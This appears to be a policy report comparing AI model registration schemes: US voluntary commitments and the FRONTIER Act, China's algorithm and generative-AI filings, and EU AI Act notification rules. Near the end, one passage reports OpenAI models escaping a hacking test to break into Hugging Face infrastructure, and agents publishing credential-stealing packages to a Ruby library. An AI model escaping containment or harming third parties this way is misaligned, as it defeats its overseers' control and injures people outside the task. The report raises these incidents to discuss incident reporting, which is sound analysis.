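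The six companies' September promises on audits and internal controls are formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not. In October the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force or "SI Force", under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

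The commitment had no dates until the SI Force met the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

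The companies promised to hire auditors quickly, by December 31, but set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also did not promise to send the auditors' findings to the government, so the audits could make the companies safer without giving officials any information about a particular model. The promises remain voluntary, though the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that deceives its customers by breaking a public promise.

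Companies do volunteer important information. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA urged immediate upgrades to cryptography in early December, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A registry form might not have produced this warning sooner, because the 2024 design has no heading for scientific discoveries a company makes with its own model.

### Compared with a registry

| Arrangement | What officials see | What binds companies | After a change of president |
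|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2024–25 | Training plans, security, test results and computing clusters | The Defense Production Act, with criminal penalties | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| NIST's testing agreements | Major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI | The agreements, which companies sign voluntarily | A new administration could let them lapse |
| Framework under Order 14409 | Participants' models, if they meet a secret test of hacking ability | Formally nothing, but the government has forced one developer to withdraw models | The next president could revoke the order |
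| Joint Commitment | Whatever the six companies pass on | Public promises | Depends on the next White House |
| Registry created by Congress, on the 2024 design | A form for every model above the threshold, updated twice a year | A statute, with fines and checks by buyers | Stays in force unless Congress repeals it |

The current arrangements let officials test the model itself, which a registry would not. A month with Tern 3 would probably teach the NSA's hackers more than Northmoor's statement that the model solved 31 of 50 exercises. But a registry would cover models that developers don't volunteer, and it would record some basic facts about every model, such as its training compute and data. A government could reasonably want both kinds of information.

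The Anthropic episode makes it harder to say which system is less burdensome for companies. A registry would impose a legal duty with a published threshold and a known penalty. Under the current system, a developer can't look up whether its model qualifies, and it might suddenly lose its market because of an export rule. A company that expected fair treatment from the White House might still prefer the current system to filling in forms, but one that had quarrelled with the White House probably wouldn't.

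Of the measures in the table, only the registry would have its own statute. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months from signature to repeal, and a new president could revoke Order 14409 as quickly in January 2029. A hostile administration might enforce a statutory registry weakly, but officials would still have a legal duty to keep it.

Revoking Biden's order left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could use it to survey developers again without a registry law. Most of the Act expires periodically, so this depends on Congress continuing to renew it. A new survey would start with a gap in the government's records, because developers have had no general federal duty to report models trained since January 2025.

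## How do the systems in China and the European Union compare with the US proposals?

China and the European Union already have rules for registering AI, though neither has quite what Hadfield or McKernon and colleagues propose. China lists services that the public can use, and its officials check a generative service's political output before it launches. The EU has a public database of AI used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants. It separately requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, and this requirement is much closer to the American proposals.

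### China's algorithm filing

China began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news stories or products to show each person. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, the rules took effect in March 2022 and cover services such as news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping. Only providers whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file, and they must also carry out a security assessment.

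The provider has ten working days after launch to file. According to Convergence Analysis, it submits its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm, and a self-assessment report. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), then issues a number and publishes a short entry with the algorithm's name, provider, product and main use. The self-assessment stays private. A company that doesn't file may have to stop updating its service and pay a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a negligible amount for a company like ByteDance.

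In January 2023 China extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must file.

This first system is fairly close to what the American proposals call registration. The provider files after launch, and the CAC can reject an incomplete form but has no score to measure the algorithm against.

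### The test for generative AI

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have faced a second, much stricter procedure. Before launch, they apply through their provincial regulator and attach a security assessment, their user agreement, their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The procedure doesn't cover models used only internally.

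A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 version, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The model then has to pass three checks:

- On a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.
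- On a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- On a sample of at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The third check prevents a chatbot from passing the second by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture. With 300 questions in each sample, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. Reviewers also read at least 4,000 items of the training data and must find at least 96 percent of them acceptable.

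The 31 risks reflect what the system was built to monitor, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls for separatism or material that damages the country's image. Companies are also supposed to look out for AI that could copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for either. An official could therefore learn little from a Chinese model's score about whether the model could design a virus.

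Convergence Analysis calls China's registry "first and foremost a tool for aligning algorithms" with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. This seems right for generative AI but somewhat too simple for the 2022 rules. As 解 and colleagues explain, those rules also forbid companies from charging customers unfairly different prices based on their habits and require them to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

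### Why many observers call it an approval

The Chinese government calls the procedure *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, and has a different word for a licence. The government may have chosen this word partly for a legal reason. Ministries and agencies issued the 2023 measures, and Chinese ministries can't create licences through their own rules.

In practice, companies wait for permission. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies got clearance. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a team from the regulator had come to the company's office to do the audit. The company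 failed the first time without getting a clear reason, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after several months.

McKernon and colleagues proposed a registry with no mandatory standards, while the Chinese procedure has several numerical ones. Critics of an American registry could reasonably cite China as a warning, since it went from requiring a form after launch to requiring a test before launch in about 17 months. But the test came from new rules for a new technology, not from officials quietly expanding the 2022 form, and the government already controlled what other media could publish.

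### What China's list contains

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions had completed a simpler registration with local regulators. The simpler route is for products that call a model someone else has already filed.

The list is growing faster than before. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 services at the end of 2025, including 446 that completed the filing that year. The list grew by another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. It gained only 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, but 133 in September and October.

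An American registry with 30 model families would be about a fortieth the size of the Chinese list. China has no compute threshold. It requires filings for models the public can use, including small companies' chatbots, but not for very powerful models that a laboratory does not release to the public. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier models China has.

Some filings are for products on particular kinds of device. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that seven of the services filed in July and August run on phones. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple had launched those features in the United States two years earlier, though the filing may not explain the whole delay.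 Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a company would register the model once and could then put it on any device.

One Chinese rule would be worth copying. Any live app that uses generative AI must show the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Under the American proposals, the bank would look up Tern 3, the invented model from the sample entry, before signing a contract. The Chinese rule would also let the bank's customers see which model was answering them, and it would help officials because a complaint about an app would come with the model's number.

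In September and October, the CAC recorded a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings. Developers revise their models often, so either most revisions don't have to be reported or companies aren't reporting them. The twice-yearly check proposed by McKernon and colleagues would at least make each company confirm that its entry was still accurate.

### The EU's public database

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes certain uses of AI, including recruitment and credit scoring, as "high-risk". Article 49 requires companies to register such a system in an EU database before selling it, and the Commission runs the database under Article 71. Most entries will be public. They list the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, the countries where it is on sale and, in most cases, its instructions. Systems for policing, migration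 and border control go into a section that only officials can see, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues described the database as mainly a contact directory. This slightly understates its use, because a rejected job applicant could look up what a recruitment tool is supposed to do. But it would reveal little about frontier AI. Tern 3 could underlie many entries or none, and the entry for a recruitment tool built on it would describe the tool. The form has no field for the compute used to train the underlying model.

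Companies have little reason to use the database yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. The rules start in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, but those systems don't have to go into the database. The omnibus didn't change Articles 49 and 71, but it postponed the definition of a high-risk system, and the duty to register can hardly apply before that definition does.

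Even then the database will have gaps. A system already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the amendment's preamble, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep it out of the database as long as the design didn't change significantly.

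Lawmakers disagreed most about systems that belong to a high-risk category but that a company concludes are harmless, for example because they only perform a narrow clerical task. The company must still register that conclusion. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty, but the EU's data protection bodies objected, and the Parliament and the member states kept it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

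They did shorten the form by removing the summary of the company's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Dropping the reasons looks like a mistake. It saves only about a paragraph of work, because the company must still write down its assessment and show it to the authorities on request. Outsiders will see which of the four permitted exemptions a company has claimed, but not why it thinks the exemption applies.

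### The EU's notification for the largest models

Frontier models come under different articles of the Act. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2024 American design, and critics object to it for the same reasons as any compute threshold.

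The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* summary. It can argue at the same time that its model shouldn't count. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, at ai-act-law.eu, also allows the Commission to designate a model that it discovers has not been reported.

Suppose Northmoor, Tern 3's developer, planned to sell the model in Europe. Training Tern 3 took 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 18 times the European threshold, and Northmoor would have known this before training began in November 2026. It would therefore have had to notify the Commission by mid-November at the latest, about three months before it had to register under the 2024 American design. A developer that used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission but wouldn't have to register in the United States under the size tests.

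The notification is short because it only has to show that the model meets the condition. Developers keep a longer record of the model's architecture, size, training data, compute and energy use, and give it to the Commission on request. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise a report on each model's risks by its launch, with updates at least every six months for their most capable models. Together, the record and the report would contain most of what McKernon and colleagues want on their form. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code, although Meta refused in 2025.

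The larger difference is that the EU also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Northmoor ran no biology tests on a model trained on genetic data. It could admit this to an American registry without breaking any rule, but it would probably be breaking the law in the EU.

These duties give European developers more reason to argue that their models don't qualify. They also make the notification more useful, since the Commission can act on what it learns.

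The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act covers models placed on the EU market, but that it is less certain whether it covers models in development or used only internally. On one reading, a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, though the Commission can't enforce this until launch. Even on that reading, the Act doesn't cover a model the company never intends to sell.

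Since August 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has received information from developers and discussed it with them. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their trade secrets. It is unclear how many models developers have reported, so an outsider can't compare the notifications with Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold to see whether any developer has failed to report a model.

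### What became of the public database for foundation models

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a draft that would have put foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, into the public database. Each entry would have described the model's data sources, abilities, foreseeable risks and test results, as well as the computing power and time used to train it. Hadfield and colleagues argued against this draft four weeks later, in July.

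France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. In December, the Parliament and the member states reached a compromise that replaced the public entry required by that clause with the notification to the Commission. The public gets the list of models and a summary of each model's training data.

The EU therefore ended up close to what Hadfield and colleagues wanted on secrecy, since officials see the sensitive details and the public sees a little. The exception is training data, where even the shortened European disclosure reveals more than their plan would. The EU differs more from their plan on substance, because it attached other duties from the start.

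### What the AI Office can do

For the first year that developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act, the Commission couldn't penalise them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office can now demand documents, access a model to test it, and order the developer to fix a problem or reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

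The 2024 American design sets fines as a percentage of revenue, which would be trivial for a start-up with little revenue. The European Union caps fines at the higher of a percentage of revenue and a fixed amount, so such a company could still owe up to €15 million.

The AI Office can also order a developer to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. This resembles Hadfield's off-switch, but the EU specifies more of the procedure. The office can act to make a developer obey the Act, or when its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

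The omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, AI Office officials can enter a company's offices, copy its records and seal its premises during an inspection. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day.

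### The systems side by side

| | China: algorithms | China: generative AI | EU: database | EU: notification | US designs, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | An algorithm | A service | An AI system built for a listed use | A model | A model, or a family of models from 2024 |
| Threshold | Could influence opinion or mobilise people | The same, for services open to the public | High-risk purpose | Capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Slightly above GPT-4 in 2023; 10²⁶ FLOP or one of three other tests in 2024 |
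| Timing | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch | Before sale, in practice from December 2027 | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing it will | Before use in 2023; before public release in 2024 |
| What the public sees | A short entry | Names of services and companies, with filing numbers | Most of the entry | A list of models and summaries of training data | Mainly whether a model is registered |
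| Power to refuse | Only for a faulty form | Yes, in practice | No | No, but the Commission can reject a claim that a model shouldn't count | No |
| Sanction | Small fine or suspension of updates | Suspension of the service and other penalties | Fines | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Loss of customers, fines and de-registration |

In the table, the EU notification and the American designs have the most in common. This is one point in favor of an American registry, because a developer that sells in Europe must already record its model's size, compute, data and architecture, and copying these facts onto an American form would take little extra work. McKernon and colleagues hoped for this when they asked for compatible registers. The EU also shows how one filing can serve many countries, since a developer notifies the Commission once for all 27 member states.

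The EU system also slightly weakens the case for a US registry. If the largest American developers already report to European regulators, the US government could ask for the same information without building much of a system of its own. The AI Act allows European regulators to share information from incident reports with their American counterparts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But it would be strange for American officials to depend on European regulators for information about American companies, and they would learn nothing about models whose developers avoided the European market.

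### Cost

Neither the Chinese nor the EU system provides a reliable figure for what registration costs. In China, most of the burden comes from testing. The Hangzhou company spent months on it, presumably mostly on changing the model's answers and waiting for officials, neither of which an American registry would require. The 2022 algorithm filing would be a fairer comparison, but there is no good evidence on how long companies spend on that form.

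According to the EU's omnibus, the AI Act has been a heavier burden than lawmakers expected, and critics of an American registry may quote this. However, the omnibus attributes the extra burden to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities for the high-risk rules, which require far more than filling in a form. Lawmakers also shortened the database entry for borderline systems to save companies money, but did not say how much it would save. The BIS estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the whole American industry is still a better guide to the time needed to report on frontier models.

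The governments have costs too. The omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but gives no amount. It lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems. This is neater than charging every developer a fee, but it can't pay for routinely reading reports from companies that follow the rules.

### Compliance and use

China's numbers show that many companies will file when filing is required for launch, but the share of companies that comply can't be calculated from them. The CAC announces which services have completed the procedure, but not how many companies applied and failed, gave up, or launched without filing. The total of 1,245 is consistent with either nearly full compliance or many services operating without having filed.

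Two incidents at OpenAI provide limited but useful evidence of whether developers report bad news to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, but it did not report an incident from May, in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

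The Institute for Law & AI suspects that unclear wording is partly to blame. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems before lawmakers added rules for models, and it covers harms such as deaths and serious property damage. The Commission reads it as including serious cybersecurity breaches, but that reading isn't binding. The Hugging Face case was also complicated because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A publicly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, which gave OpenAI a clearer reason to report.

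An American registry would have the same weakness wherever developers had to use their own judgment to fill in the form. A developer can decide that an incident wasn't serious or that a risk wasn't worth mentioning, but it can hardly misread a question about the number of parameters.

There is even less evidence about what officials do with the information. The AI Office says it has used this information in talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks, which is roughly what Hadfield hopes American officials would do. It hasn't shown how any model became safer as a result, and it has had the power to order changes for only four months.

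In China, the most visible use of model registration is promotion. The Beijing Municipal Government boasted in January, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), that the city had more than 200 registered models, 30 percent of the national total. When a city competes to have the most filings, its officials have a reason to help local companies register, and perhaps to be lenient. American politicians could be tempted to compete over the number of registered models in the same way.

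## How far has Congress taken up registration?

By December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring AI developers to register themselves or their models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, comes closest. It would require the largest developers to register with the Commerce Department, but the filings would describe the companies rather than their models. The result would be more like an ordinary company register than the model registry that Hadfield or McKernon and colleagues proposed.

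Most of the other proposals in Congress would require more than registration. Developers would have to pass a test or get permission, and officials would learn which models exist through that process.

### 2023 to 2025: registration inside stricter schemes

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for AI legislation in September 2023, two months after the Carnegie commentary. It would have required companies to "register with an independent oversight body" if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

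The senators' framework resembles Hadfield's proposal, but they presented it as licensing. A company would have needed programs for managing risks, testing models before release, controlling its data and reporting accidents. The senators also wanted a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted only the government to see the sensitive details. The framework was an outline for later bills, so it had no compute threshold or schedule of fines.

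The 2024 framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. A developer would have had to notify the oversight body before starting to train one and obtain a licence before releasing it. Low-risk models might have been licensed for open release, and riskier ones for release only to vetted customers. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would also have had to report big purchases and check who their customers were.

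Notification before training would have given officials earlier warning than the registry that scholars proposed in 2024. But notification was only the first step towards a licence, and the senators did not propose a lasting registry that developers would keep up to date.

The same four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, in December 2024. Its table of contents on govinfo lists a section on setting up the new office in Commerce and another on oversight of frontier models, computer chips and rented computing. The bill had no realistic chance of passing, because that Congress ended about two weeks later and unfinished bills then lapse. Romney, one of its main sponsors, retired at the same time.

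Hawley and Blumenthal took a different approach in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an Energy Department testing program and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Developers could not release a system without complying, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

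That bill would give officials far more information than the registry McKernon and colleagues propose, which would not collect model weights. A leak would also be more dangerous, because a thief who broke into the Energy Department's program might find the models themselves. The bill has not become law either.

An agency that tests or licenses every frontier model would end up with a list of them, so these three schemes would also create a sort of register. The scholars wanted a register that didn't require developers to get permission for their models, but the senators most interested in frontier AI did not propose one between 2023 and 2025.

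### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its first title dealt with the governance of frontier AI. Other parts ranged from workforce training to international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

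Most of the argument was about state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden them for three years. The head of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and then rewrote the draft's Commerce Department provisions as a separate bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional announcements. The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, had narrower limits on state law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had been uneasy about the June draft but called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases.

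A House bill would require developers of frontier models to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This kind of notification requirement would tell officials about a danger once a developer had found it, but would not give them a list of models that nobody has checked for dangers.

### Who would register under the FRONTIER Act

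Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other House members. The six sponsors were split evenly between the parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the act "a visibility bill at heart". Hadfield also describes the purpose of a registry as visibility.

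The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. All of them have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months in total and include a company's affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
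|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The same, plus registration, a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed private organisation |

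Registration begins at the middle tier. The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but it is easier to meet because it requires $1 billion over three years rather than in a single year. It also counts spending on any kind of AI. This would rarely cover a bank or car maker that was only experimenting, since the company must also have trained a model above the compute threshold.

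The revenue test oddly exempts developers that spend heavily on AI but earn little from it. If Northmoor, the invented developer of Tern 3, spent $1.6 billion on AI over three years but took in only $45 million from customers, it would not have to register. Neither would a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing because it kept its models for its own research. Outsiders know least about this second kind of developer. It would still have to report serious incidents, but officials might not know it existed until it reported one.

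A laboratory owned by a rich parent company would normally qualify through the parent's revenue, but the bill's definition of an affiliate leaves some doubt about this. The definition covers companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might decide that Congress couldn't have meant this, but a few extra words in the definition would remove the doubt.

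The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, could raise all these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the compute threshold and include them. This arrangement protects small companies from officials who want to expand the register, but it suits a register of the very largest developers better than one meant to cover all dangerous models.

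### What registering would involve

The duty is in section 4(k), under the title "Registration and Disclosure". A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the Under Secretary and paid a fee. The statement must contain:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business
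- the address of its main office and of each office in the United States
- its major owners
- three people whom officials can contact, one of them responsible for answering questions about the Act

The ownership rule is the most detailed part. A privately held developer must list everyone who has held at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded developer, or one with a publicly traded parent, must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Google would therefore probably list only its parent, Alphabet. A private company with a dozen big investors might have to list them all, so an official could see whether a foreign government's investment fund had recently held a stake. Unlike the form in the 2024 design, the bill requires developers to disclose ownership.

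The bill doesn't require any information about the models. Northmoor would have to give its address, its owners and its three contacts, but would not need to mention Tern 3. If it released a Tern 4 the next year with ten times the compute, it wouldn't have to update its registration. It would have to renew the statement once a year, or sooner if it sold a frontier model to another company or if important information in the statement changed.

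The words "develop" and "operate" make the duty unusually broad. Unlike the 2024 design, section 4(k) covers internal use, so a company that meets the financial tests must register even if it never releases the model.

New developers would get 90 days to file. For companies that already qualify, the duty would start a year after the bill became law. If the law had been in force for more than a year and Northmoor met the financial tests, it would have qualified by 1 December 2026, because it began training Tern 3 in November. Its statement would have been due by 1 March 2027, the day it planned to release the model. Officials would learn of a new company at about the same time as under the 2024 design, but they would learn of an established company's plans for a new model only through other parts of the bill.

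The fees must cover the cost of running the register, which would be small. IFP uses a rate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. If two officials did the work at that rate and ten companies filed, each company would pay $70,000 a year.

### The penalty

A company that failed to register, filed false information or didn't pay the fee would owe $10,000 a day. Over a year this comes to $3.65 million, which is about 1 percent of annual AI spending for a company just above the $1 billion threshold and about a tenth of 1 percent for one just above the $10 billion threshold. The minimum penalty in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill is $1 million a day, a hundred times as much.

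A low fine may be enough, because the form would take an afternoon to complete and reveal little. A company that was late for an innocent reason would have no reason to keep refusing, but one that wanted to conceal its owners might choose to pay $3.65 million a year in fines.

The Attorney General may have a stronger way to enforce registration. Another subsection allows fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking any rule in section 4, including registration. Courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one, so the lower fine for failing to register would probably apply. But the same subsection also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, which the registration clause does not. A judge might therefore order an unregistered company to stop operating its models until it filed, which would matter much more to the company than either fine. State attorneys general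 who joined the scheme could bring these cases too.

### What officials would learn about the models

The bill does require developers to disclose information about models, but through separate duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework. The summaries must be in a machine-readable format, so an official or a journalist could gather them into a single database fairly easily.

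The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. If a release is confidential for security reasons, as when a company gives only selected organisations access to a model, the company can delay publishing the report if it gives it to the Under Secretary immediately.

Large developers would also publish a safety framework describing how they assess risks, protect their weights and respond to incidents. Every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule, they would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. If an incident threatened someone's life, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement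 agency within 24 hours.

Together, these reports contain much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted on their form: the model's purpose, its tests, its security and its accident plan. They would also be more up to date than a registry entry that the developer updates twice a year. But section 4 does not require developers to report a model's size, architecture, training data or training compute.

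The bill applies only to companies that have passed 10²⁶ operations, but no company has to file its total, so each developer would decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold. To find out whether an unregistered company should have registered, an official would have to start an investigation or consult outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. The rule would be much easier to enforce if every company that met the financial tests had to report its compute total in one extra line on the disclosure statement.

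Employees could also tell officials about a company that hid a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public, presumably including employees, report critical incidents in confidence, but failing to register is not a critical incident.

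### The scholarly design, clause by clause

| Feature | Proposals of 2023 and 2024 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | Models | Companies |
| Information about models | Central to the filing | None in the filing, though some in other reports |
| What the public sees | Mainly whether a model is registered | A list of registered companies, and reports on each model with deletions |
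| Buyers' duty to check | Yes | No |
| De-registration | Yes | No, but the government could issue emergency orders |
| Models used only internally | Not covered by the 2024 design | The company must register to develop or operate them |

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls the list of companies a "public registry". The Under Secretary would have to publish the list without the contact details, but it is unclear whether the owners' names would appear. The reports on individual models are closer to what the scholars proposed, because officials would receive them in full and the public would see a version without the secrets. Hadfield and colleagues suggested much the same compromise in 2023, while McKernon and colleagues wanted considerably more secrecy.

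Section 4(k) places no duty on customers. If a bank used an unregistered developer's model, only the developer would face a fine. This is the largest omission, because the scholars relied on buyers to enforce registration. It matters most for foreign developers with no American assets. The bill covers companies in foreign commerce, but their American customers could keep buying from them.

The Under Secretary could not refuse a statement on the grounds that a model looked dangerous, or cancel one later. Even a false statement would lead to the daily fine rather than removal from the register.

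According to the summary, a separate section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

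This power is narrower than Hadfield's off-switch and has clearer rules about evidence and time. Keeping it separate from the registration paperwork also makes registration less likely to become a licence. According to the sponsors' summary, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, the administration would have had a harder time using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models. Officials might still have cited another ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

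### Did the scholars influence the bill?

The FRONTIER Act resembles Hadfield's proposal for a market of licensed private regulators more than her proposal for a registry. The bill would have the Under Secretary license "independent verification organizations". Each would propose its own tests and methods for judging whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The organizations would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The Under Secretary could revoke an organization's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous.

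The close resemblance doesn't prove that the idea came from Hadfield. Neither the registration clause nor the sponsors' announcement names Hadfield, Cuéllar, O'Reilly or McKernon. Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" without naming them. The idea could also have come from one of the many groups that commented on the draft during the seven weeks, or from financial regulation, where private auditors are familiar.

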